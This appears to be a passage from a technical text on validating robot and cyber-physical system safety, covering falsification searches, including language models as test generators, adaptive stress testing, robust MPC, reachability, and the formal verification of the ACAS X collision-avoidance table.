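Wan and colleagues found their nine planner flaws with PlanFuzz, and Vemprala and Kapoor used a moving robot to make simulated drones crash. Both teams searched for counterexamples automatically, which engineers call *falsification*. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats falsification as an optimisation problem. The robot's software, the simulator and a written rule stay fixed, while the search chooses the disturbance x. The disturbance can be a sequence, such as the wind strength at every time step, and many tools also choose the starting state. The search succeeds when the simulated motion f(x) breaks the rule.

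### Turning a rule into a score

A search makes faster progress if each run gets a score for how close it came to breaking the rule. *Signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, provides such a score. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, such as "the distance to the pallet is at least 0.5 metres". The words *and*, *or* and *not* combine these statements, and the operators *always*, *eventually* and *until* apply them to a period of time.

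Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard definition of the *robustness score*:

- A basic statement scores the margin by which it holds, which is negative if it fails.
- *Not* reverses the sign.
- *And* takes the lower of two scores, and *or* takes the higher.
- *Always* takes the lowest score over the period, and *eventually* takes the highest.

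Suppose a cart brakes for a pallet under the rule "always stay at least 0.5 metres away", and its distances at three moments are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 metres. The margins are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 metres, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.1. If the last distance were 0.4 metres, the score would be −0.1 and the run would be a counterexample. This score is called robustness, but it describes a single run, not the controller's robustness.

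The *eventually* operator can detect a robot that gets stuck. If the rule is "within 60 seconds, come within 0.1 metres of the loading bay" and the cart never gets closer than 0.3 metres, the score is −0.2. The rule needs a deadline because a finite simulation cannot show that the cart would never arrive. Wan and colleagues therefore had to check the planner's code as well as the simulation.

Scores can also mislead a search when a rule mixes units. Suppose the cart must stay at least 0.5 metres away and keep its motor below 3,000 revolutions per minute. With margins of 0.1 metres and 200 revolutions per minute, the score is the smaller number, 0.1. A disturbance that cuts the second margin from 200 to 1 leaves the score at 0.1, so the score does not reflect the progress towards a failure. Corso and colleagues suggest rescaling the quantities, but this requires knowing their ranges in advance.

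### Random and evolutionary search

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car as their main example. The search picks seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds. The car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. With no braking and full throttle at only the first three points, the car reaches 119.6 in that time, for a score of 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and breaks the rule.

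Random search needs only a simulator. In the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification and falsification tools, it was allowed up to 1,500 simulations per attempt and found counterexamples in all ten attempts for 12 of the 21 rules that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later used. But it never made the car break the speed limit. If a counterexample requires five of the ten numbers to each lie in the best twentieth of their range, a random draw succeeds on average once in 3.2 million tries.

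*Evolutionary search*, which PlanFuzz uses, also needs a score, so it can keep and recombine the cases closest to a failure. Corso and colleagues report that these methods can handle very large numbers of inputs but are not guaranteed to converge. They can stall in a local minimum or where the score is flat. For example, some of the competition's rules concern the car's gear, which changes in whole steps, so many different inputs have the same score.

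### Bayesian optimisation and a designer who plays against a tester

*Bayesian optimisation* is useful when each simulation takes minutes and running thousands would take too long. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses the model to estimate the score μ of any untried case and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. It next runs the case with the lowest μ − cσ, where a larger c makes the search explore more. With c = 2, it runs a case predicted at 0.5 ± 0.2 before one at 0.3 ± 0.05, because the first could plausibly score lower.

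The method assumes that similar cases have similar scores. The isolated perception errors that Sadeghi found in driving planners break this assumption, so the search could easily miss them. The usual statistical model also becomes impractical with many inputs or many past runs.

An early example in robotics is *Automatic Testing and MiniMax Optimization of System Parameters for Best Worst-Case Performance* (Wabersich and Toussaint, 2015), which describes a game between a designer and a tester. The designer chooses robot settings that should perform as well as possible in the worst case, and the tester then looks for the environment in which those settings do worst. Both use Bayesian optimisation, and the tester runs a complete search for each choice of settings the designer tries.

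In one simulation, a two-armed PR2 robot had to move an object between tables. The tester could shift an obstacle by up to 15 centimetres and a table by up to 10. Each run's score combined planning time, execution time and the error in the object's final position, so higher scores were worse. With the default planner, the tester settled on the hardest arrangement after 22 simulations. Of six path planners, the default had the highest worst-case score, at 1.00, and RRT-Connect, which is related to the random trees described earlier, had the lowest, at 0.54.

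Wabersich and Toussaint also tuned two weights of a controller that balances a triple pendulum on a moving cart, while the tester chose the shape and timing of a push. This took 704 simulations. Another method, which tests each setting only against a growing list of hard cases, took 696, but its worst case was about 3% worse. In both experiments, the tester chose only two or three numbers, so the planner ranking may not hold for other scenes.

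### Learning the robot's dynamics first

Bayesian optimisation learns how inputs affect the score, but not how the robot moves. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, learn the motion itself, so each run provides much more information. Their method, published in February, works as follows:

1. Run the system with a random input and record its motion.
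2. Train a neural network to predict how fast each part of the state changes.
3. Fit a short formula to the network's predictions.
4. Use an optimal control solver to find the input with the lowest score according to the formula.
5. Run that input on the original system. If it does not break the rule, add the recording to the training data and return to step 2.

The solver exploits errors in the formula, just as planners exploit errors in world models. This does little harm here because step 5 exposes each false counterexample, and the next round of training uses it to correct the model.

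The solver also needs a smooth score, so Kötz and colleagues replace the minimum of the margins a₁, a₂, … with

−(1/k) ln(e^(−ka₁) + e^(−ka₂) + …).

The formula approaches the true minimum as k grows, but the paper uses k = 2 to keep the problem manageable. For the braking cart's margins of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives −0.24 instead of 0.1, so it reports a false violation. Step 5 would reject this violation too.

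The method works only on systems whose state changes smoothly, so it cannot yet handle one that switches between modes, such as a car changing gear. Most of the extra rounds in the experiments occurred because the solver failed to find a solution. Rules that nest one time operator inside another also make the problem the solver must solve much larger.

### Language models as falsifiers

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues described a search in which a language model generates each test. The prompt contains the rule, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts, each with its score, the system's outputs, and the moment that determined the score. The model generates one new input, the simulator runs it, and the process repeats until the score is negative.

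One study tested GPT-5-mini on 21 rules for five simulated systems, with ten attempts per rule and up to 100 simulations per attempt. It compared the model with the best ARCH-COMP 2025 tool for each rule, which was allowed 1,500 simulations. The model came first on 14 rules, including two ties. For six rules, including the car's speed limit, its first input was a counterexample in all ten attempts. It found no counterexamples for four other rules, although an existing tool had found them in every attempt.

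The names of the inputs explain much of this success. With a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, and inputs identified only by number, breaking the speed limit took 25 simulations on average, and one attempt in ten failed. When the prompt named the throttle and brake and stated the rule, the average fell to 1.4. But for one rule about a line of cars following each other, the same kind of information reduced successful attempts from ten to five.

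The model's advantage over purely numerical methods may be smaller than Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest when they say that success on the first input is essentially impossible for such methods. A numerical tool that began by holding the throttle and brake at their limits would have only four combinations to try, and one of them is full throttle with no braking. The benchmarks are also public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them in its training data. Each proposal for the car took about 82 seconds, so the method suits slow simulators best.

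Both 2026 studies included a benchmark in which a neural network controls a magnet floating above a coil. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those attempts. FReaK, the strongest existing tool, also learns a model of the system, but its model is linear.

| Rule for the magnet | Random search | FReaK | Learned dynamics | Language model |
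|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle near the target within 2 seconds | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (3.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| The same, with a looser tolerance | 0 | 10 (30.9) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
| Follow a set pattern in the first 3 seconds | 0 | 10 (192.3) | 6 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |

The method of Kötz and colleagues was limited to ten simulations per attempt. They also did not count inputs that broke the rule if the solver had failed to converge, although such inputs would still be useful to a tester. The language model's perfect result on the last rule did not depend on the inputs' names, since GPT-5-nano matched it with numbered inputs. The competition let each team decide how its inputs could vary over time, so some of the differences in results may come from that choice rather than from the search method.

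### The worst failure and the likeliest

Minimising the score leads towards the most severe violation, which may be extremely unlikely. Suppose a wet patch makes the cart stop 0.35 metres from the pallet, which scores −0.15, and an oil spill makes it hit the pallet, which scores −0.5. If the floor is wet once a month and oily once in a century, a search for the lowest score still returns the oil spill. The oil spill is the right result if someone may spill oil on purpose, but the wet patch matters more if failures happen only by chance.

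*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the likeliest failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train an agent to choose a disturbance at every step of a simulation. It needs a model of how probable each disturbance is, and receives these rewards:

- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability at each step
- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the closest distance to a failure if it does not.

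Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the failures the agent finds, the likeliest sequence earns the highest reward. For example, three mildly unusual disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each have a total reward of −6.9 before the bonus, which is higher than the −8.3 for two disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each and a very rare one with a probability of 0.001.

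Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to test a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Starting from 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near-collision in 18. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. They also ran the prototype alongside its predecessor to look for cases in which only one failed. This search found 28 near-collisions for the new system and 39 for the old one.

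The rewards can also steer the search away from failures, because unlikely disturbances reduce the reward immediately, while the bonus for finding a failure comes only at the end. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that without a distance measure to guide it, an agent may learn to take only likely actions and never find a failure. They used go-explore instead, which found collisions between a car and a pedestrian in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

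The most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. If one failure sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 50 others each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 50 together are five times as likely as the first. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods because they tend to converge on a single failure.

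Engineers can estimate the total risk with *importance sampling*, which tests rare conditions more often than they occur and then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose one day in 10,000 is icy, but half the test runs have ice. Each icy run then counts as 1/5,000 of a run. If 300 of 1,000 runs fail, all of them on ice, the estimated probability of failure is 0.3/5,000, or 6 in 100,000.

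### What a find proves

A counterexample proves that one version of the software breaks one rule in one simulator. Whether the real robot would fail too depends partly on the size of the violation. The simulated car exceeded its limit of 120 by 0.2, so a tiny error in the engine model could mean that the real car stays within the limit. The cart that stops 15 centimetres too close to the pallet would still break its rule if the simulator were wrong by 5 centimetres. Simulator errors can also hide failures that would occur on the real robot.

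Some counterexamples are unrealistic because the simulator leaves something out. Several near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found happened after a pilot manoeuvred against the system's advice or suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Real pilots rarely do this, partly because they receive an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which the simulator did not include. In other cases, the rule may be at fault. Kötz and colleagues broke the magnet's rule by changing the target so often that the magnet could never settle, which may only mean that the rule should require the target to stay still.

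A search can avoid many unrealistic counterexamples by penalising disturbances that are improbable or break traffic laws. But an attacker may do what ordinary users never would, and an unrealistic case can also reveal a real design flaw. In simulations with three aircraft, Lee and colleagues found that all three could receive conflicting messages and then instructions to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

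### When a search finds nothing

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification among the methods that give weaker guarantees than formal verification. A search can miss a counterexample that exists. For one rule about the car's gears, the language model found no counterexample in 1,000 simulations across ten attempts, while FReaK needed fewer than nine simulations on average to find one. Lee and colleagues likewise could not tell whether the encounters without a near-collision were safe or whether their search had missed something.

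Random tests without a failure show only that failures are probably rare. If a robot failed at least once in 1,000 runs on average, it would have at most a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 1.8 million runs to support the same conclusion. Neither figure applies to a guided search, because each run depends on earlier ones and the search does not sample cases at their natural frequencies.

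Engineers can also measure how much of the space of disturbances their tests cover. But a grid with ten values for each of the ten numbers in the car example has ten billion points, and a failure could still lie between them.

### From a found case to a proof by hand

Searches often return messy cases. Suppose one finds the run in which the cart stops 0.35 metres from the pallet, and the scene contains eight disturbances: a wet patch, a gust, two workers, a flickering light and three missed sonar echoes. *Delta debugging*, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced, can find the ones that matter. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* gives the algorithm:

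1. Split the disturbances into two groups and run each group alone. If one still causes the failure, keep only that group and start again.
2. Otherwise, try leaving out one group at a time, and keep whatever still fails.
3. If nothing smaller fails, split the disturbances into smaller groups and repeat.
4. Stop when removing any single disturbance makes the failure disappear.

If the wet patch alone is to blame, the algorithm goes from eight disturbances to four, two and one in at most six runs.

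Standard delta debugging assumes that a test case always gives the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) develops versions for simulations whose results vary randomly between runs. If the wet patch causes a failure in only 30% of runs, one run would miss it 70% of the time, and ten runs would all miss it about 3% of the time.

With only the wet patch left, the designer can replace the simulator with a formula. The cart travels at 2 metres per second and starts to brake 1.6 metres from the pallet. If its braking is b metres per second squared, it needs 2²/(2b) = 2/b metres to stop. As long as it does not reach the pallet, its score is

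1.6 − 2/b − 0.5 = 1.1 − 2/b.

On a dry floor b is 2, so the score is 0.1, as in the first example. On the wet patch b is 1.6 and the score is −0.15. The score is negative whenever b is below about 1.82 (2/1.1), so losing a little over 9% of the braking breaks the rule.

The simulation showed a failure on one wet patch, while the formula covers every floor with too little grip. The formula also shows that the cart can avoid the failure by starting to brake at least 0.5 + 2/b metres from the pallet, using the lowest b that the designer expects. If b could fall to 1, that distance would be 2.5 metres. The proof assumes that the cart brakes at a constant rate from 2 metres per second, which an engineer can check by testing the real cart on a wet floor with a tape measure.

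## How robustness is proved

A falsification search tests one disturbance at a time, while a proof covers a whole set of them. Such a proof usually shows that a stated property holds for every disturbance in the set. The proof about the braking cart, for example, showed that the cart would keep its distance from the pallet on every floor with at least a certain grip.

The set can also describe an attacker with limited resources. In *Controller Synthesis for Linear Time-varying Systems with Adversaries* (2015), Huang, Wang and colleagues look for a list of commands that keeps a robot safe and brings it to its goal under every attack within an energy budget b, which limits the sum of the squares of the attacker's pushes. If each push moves the robot directly, the attacker can shift it by up to √(bt) metres in t steps. With a budget of 0.04, a single push can move the robot up to 0.2 metres,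 but 25 pushes of 0.04 metres in the same direction move it 1 metre.

For linear systems, Huang and colleagues calculate this shift exactly and plan with enough clearance to allow for it. Their algorithm either finds a suitable list of commands or proves that none exists. It ran in minutes on systems with up to 16 state variables, the number in their helicopter model.

### Planning inside a tube

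A robot that follows a fixed list of commands cannot correct its drift, so the clearance it needs keeps growing. *Tube MPC* adds feedback, which keeps the drift within a fixed distance of the plan. Suppose a drone flies down a warehouse aisle and must stay within 1 metre of the centre line. Its sideways position x changes at each step according to

x′ = x + u + w,

where u is the command and w is a gust that moves the drone by at most 0.1 metres.

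1. The planner ignores the gusts and plans positions z with commands v, so z′ = z + v.
2. The drone applies u = v − 0.5(x − z), which corrects half of its current error.
3. The error e = x − z then follows e′ = 0.5e + w.
4. If e is at most 0.2 in size, the next error is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A drone that starts on its plan therefore never strays more than 0.2 metres from it.
5. The planner replaces the limit of 1 metre with 0.8, and the real drone stays within 1 metre.

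The corrections use up to 0.1 metres of each command, so if the motors can move the drone 0.5 metres per step, the plan can use only 0.4 metres.

The fourth step is a *Lyapunov argument*, which tracks a single number measuring how far the system is from where it should be. Here that number is the size of the error, which shrinks at every step while it is above 0.2.

*Min-max MPC* instead looks for the plan that performs best under the worst sequence of disturbances. Even with two possible gusts per step, a horizon of 20 steps has about a million sequences. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, call the computation prohibitive and extend tube MPC to nonlinear robots. Their method requires a way to measure the distance between the real and planned states such that some feedback can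 shrink that distance by a fixed factor at every step. The planner needs only a few numbers describing this measure, so planning takes only moderately longer than ordinary MPC.

Their tube can also change size along the plan. If gusts near an open loading door could reach 0.3 metres, the drone's tube would grow towards 0.6 metres there. The planner accounts for this and can choose a calmer route.

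Tubes are often wider than they need to be. If the gusts were random and evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1, the drone's typical error would be about 0.07 metres, a third of what the tube allows. The planner would still reject a gap with only 0.15 metres on either side of the drone. The guarantee holds only for gusts within the stated bound. Gusts of 0.15 metres can push the error to 0.3, so a drone with a planned position of 0.8 could end up at 1.1.

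### A game against the disturbance

Tube MPC fixes its feedback rule before it plans. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* considers every possible rule by treating the problem as a game, in which the controller picks a command and the disturbance then does its worst. The basic calculation works backwards:

1. Start with all the states that are safe now.
2. Keep only those from which some command leads back into the set, whatever the disturbance does.
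3. Repeat until the set stops changing or is empty.

Suppose the drone's motors can move it only 0.05 metres per step, while gusts can still move it 0.1. Each repetition removes 0.05 metres from each side of the safe region. After 20 repetitions nothing is left, so no controller can guarantee that the drone stays in the aisle for 20 steps. If the motors can move it 0.1 metres or more, the region never shrinks.

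To include a goal and a cost, Gleirscher (2025), in *Solvability of Approximate Reach-Avoid Games*, uses a version of the Bellman equation with an adversary in it:

V(x, k) = the minimum over u of the maximum over d of [ L(x, u, d) + V(x′, k + 1) ].

Here k is the time step, d is the disturbance, L is the cost of one step and x′ is the next state. L is prohibitively high in a collision, and so is the final cost if the robot has not reached its goal. The robot can reach its goal safely within the horizon from any state with a value below that level.

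Computing time is proportional to the product of the numbers of steps, states, commands and disturbances. With 100 values for each state variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. For 100 steps, ten commands and ten disturbances, a computer that performs a billion evaluations a second needs a tenth of a second for two variables and about four months for six. Gleirscher reduces the work slightly by computing only the part of the space around the robot.

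The result also depends on the obstacles and the distance to the goal. A robot whose motors can't cancel every disturbance may still reach a nearby goal, while even a robot with strong enough motors fails if the obstacles leave no gap wide enough to allow for its delayed reactions.

### Comparing a controller with one that knew the future

Methods based on tubes and reachability games guard against the worst disturbance, whether or not it occurs. A *regret bound* instead limits how much worse the controller can do than the best one that could have been chosen knowing which disturbances occurred. Snyder, Booker and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning for Obstacle Avoidance*, define regret as the largest possible difference between the two controllers' scores over all sequences of disturbances. Their controller works out each past disturbance from the robot's motion and continually adjusts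 its corrections accordingly.

Snyder and colleagues prove that the controller's regret over T steps grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per step shrinks over time. It is about ten times smaller over 10,000 steps than over 100. The proof assumes that deviations from the planned path follow a linear model. They also ran the controller on a four-legged robot crossing a dense field of obstacles.

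Low regret does not guarantee safety. The score adds up the squared distance to the nearest obstacle at each step, minus penalties for large deviations and commands, so one collision in 10,000 steps hardly changes it. If every controller in the comparison would have collided, a controller with no regret may collide too.

A competitive bound limits a ratio of costs, like the competitive ratios for exploring robots, but here the comparison is with a controller that knew every future disturbance. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, proves such a bound for an MPC controller whose forecasts come from an unreliable machine-learning model. The controller plans with

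λ × forecast + (1 − λ) × default,

where the default might be "no wind" and λ is the controller's confidence in the forecast, between 0 and 1. If the forecast is a gust of 0.3 metres and λ is 0.5, the controller plans for 0.15. Once it has observed what really happened, it adjusts λ in the direction that would have reduced its past errors.

Li proves that the cost ratio is at most (1 + √ζ)². The number ζ combines the errors from the limited horizon, from the forecasts and from learning λ, all relative to the lowest possible cost. With ζ = 0.01 the ratio is at most 1.21, and with ζ = 1 it is at most 4. If A and B measure the total squared errors of the forecasts and the defaults, the forecast part of ζ is proportional to

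AB/(A + B).

The formula gives zero when the forecasts are perfect and never more than B, however bad they are. When the forecast and the default are wrong in exactly the same way, the formula is too low by a factor of two because no value of λ helps, but this changes only the constant.

In a simulation, a robot had to follow a looping path for 200 steps, and an attacker corrupted the forecasts at two of every five steps during the middle third. Standard MPC became unstable. Li's controller lowered λ to almost zero and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested.

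A cleverer attacker could first send accurate forecasts to build up the controller's confidence. The controller can judge a forecast only after the period it covers has ended, which took five steps in the simulation, so the attacker could corrupt five commands before λ began to fall. The theorem limits the robot's cost but does not prove that the robot stays safe, because the proof assumes that a command which respects the constraints under one possible forecast respects them under all the others. Under this assumption, a command that brakes a cart safely on a dry floor would also have to brake it safely on ice.

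### Why no program can check every controller

A program that could take any controller and decide whether its regret stays below a given limit would be very useful. Bellis, Denil and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for the Competitive Analysis of Model Predictive Controllers*, prove that no such program can exist for *hybrid* systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a change of gear. They define regret as the controller's highest cost minus the lowest cost that any alternative could achieve. Their proof turns a problem already known to be unsolvable into a question about regret:

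1. Take any hybrid system and any target state.
2. Add a choice at the start. A controller can wait, at a cost of 0, or enter the system, at a cost of 1.
3. Raise the cost to 2 if the system reaches the target state.
4. A controller that always enters then has a regret of 2 if the target is reachable and 1 if it is not.

A program that could always distinguish these two cases could also decide whether any hybrid system can reach any given state. That problem is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm solves it correctly in every case. Bellis and colleagues also prove the converse, so the two problems are equally hard.

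Some controllers, such as the one for the drone in the aisle, can still be proved robust simply, but a general checking tool must sometimes return "unknown" or run forever.

### Learning from a failed proof

Many tools analyse an *abstraction*, a simpler system that can do everything the real one can and possibly more. If the abstraction never breaks a rule, neither does the real system. If the abstraction does break a rule, the real system may break it too, or the abstraction may be too crude. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* uses each false alarm to make the abstraction more precise.

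Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the drone's error never exceeds 0.25 metres, using an abstraction that records only which 0.4-metre interval the error is in.

1. The error starts at zero, which is in the interval from 0 to 0.4. This interval includes 0.3, so the proof fails and the tool returns a path that ends at 0.3.
2. The engineer replays the path on the real equation. From zero, one gust can produce an error of at most 0.1, so this was a false alarm.
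3. The tool splits the interval at 0.2 and does the same on the negative side.
4. From any error between −0.2 and 0.2, the next error is again between −0.2 and 0.2. The proof succeeds.

If the replay had confirmed the failure, the engineer would have had to change the controller instead.

Bellis and colleagues apply this idea to MPC, using a neural network trained to imitate the controller. A reachability tool searches for a situation in which the network's regret is too high. If the real MPC controller behaves differently in that situation, they add the case to the training data and retrain the network. A successful proof covers only the network, not the original controller, so they run the network on the robot, which is also faster. They tried the method on a cart with a pendulum and on a motion-planning problem, and concluded that it still needs too much manual work.

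### ACAS X and its table of advice

Researchers have compared the design of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues tested with tree search, with a proof, and used the cases where the comparison failed to improve the system. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X to replace an older system. It advises pilots to climb, descend or keep within a vertical speed limit, and is designed to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

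The advice comes from a large table of scores. The designers modelled how aircraft are likely to move, gave near-collisions a large penalty and alerts a small one, and used dynamic programming to score every possible piece of advice in each state. In flight, the software interpolates between the stored scores and picks the highest-scoring advice. This method optimises the average result, so the advice may still be bad in a rare encounter.

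The table was too large to verify directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, instead worked out when each piece of advice is safe and then compared the table with the result. For "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more", the reasoning is as follows:

1. Find the lowest path that obeys the advice. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until it climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, then holds that speed.
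2. A pilot who obeys the advice always flies on this path or above it.
3. If the other aircraft is always more than 500 feet to the side of the lowest path or more than 100 feet below it, there can be no near-collision.
4. The positions from which this is true form the *safe region* for that advice.

They then used a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step, to show that no near-collision can occur if the system gives each piece of advice only inside its safe region. The proof covers any number of changes of advice and every way of following it. It works by induction, because an aircraft that follows safe advice stays in the safe region, and new advice must pass the same test. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for generating such regions automatically, the original proof took hundreds of hours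 of human work.

### What the comparison exposed

Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 points in version 13 of the table. They counted a point as a counterexample if its advice was outside the safe region while some other available advice was inside. With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all points. The remaining points were not all safe, because at some of them no available advice was inside the safe region.

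In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and the two are closing at 180 feet a second. The pilot is climbing at 50 feet a second and the other aircraft is descending at the same rate. Without advice, they would pass after about 22 seconds, more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after climbing another 155 feet, the other aircraft descends 1,111 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart.

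The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would pass each other, and the developers began to improve the timing part of the system. They had also found this type of behaviour in their own simulations, without the proof.

Many of the other counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X can correct its advice later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extended the proof to advice that is safe only if suitable further advice follows. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

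The remaining cases are more serious because follow-up advice may come too late. In one, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart vertically, and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. The pilot is already descending at 2,000 feet a minute, and the strongest descent advice is 2,500 feet a minute, too small an increase to prevent a near-collision. Advice to climb at the start would have prevented it. Jeannin and colleagues turned such cases into test encounters for the designers.

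They also discussed with the developers three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X: penalising unsafe advice when computing the table, lowering its score in flight, or checking the final choice and replacing it if necessary. The last option resembles a safety filter and, like one, depends on a correct model.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers every position in a safe region, but the comparison checked only the points stored in the table. Between two points, interpolation can select advice that is best at neither. Suppose advice A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. A is selected at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them A and B each score 5 and C scores 6, so C is selected. If C is unsafe there, checking only the stored points will miss it.

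The model also assumes that sensors are perfect and that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Sensor errors or a turn by a confused pilot can break these assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) partly relaxes them by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions. The safe regions must then hold against the choices the model allows that aircraft, including ones that interfere with the avoidance manoeuvre.

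Changing a model normally means proving its safety again. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reduces this work with machine-checked proofs that relate one version of a model to another. In its ACAS X example, the original safety proof describes the safe region by a condition on all future times, while the comparison with the table needs explicit formulas for the region's boundary. Safety with the explicit formulas follows easily from the earlier proof.

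Simulation covers behaviour that these models leave out. EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) evaluates a proposed change to the airliner version of ACAS X in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Such a test can estimate how often the system fails in ordinary European traffic, but not how it would perform under attack.
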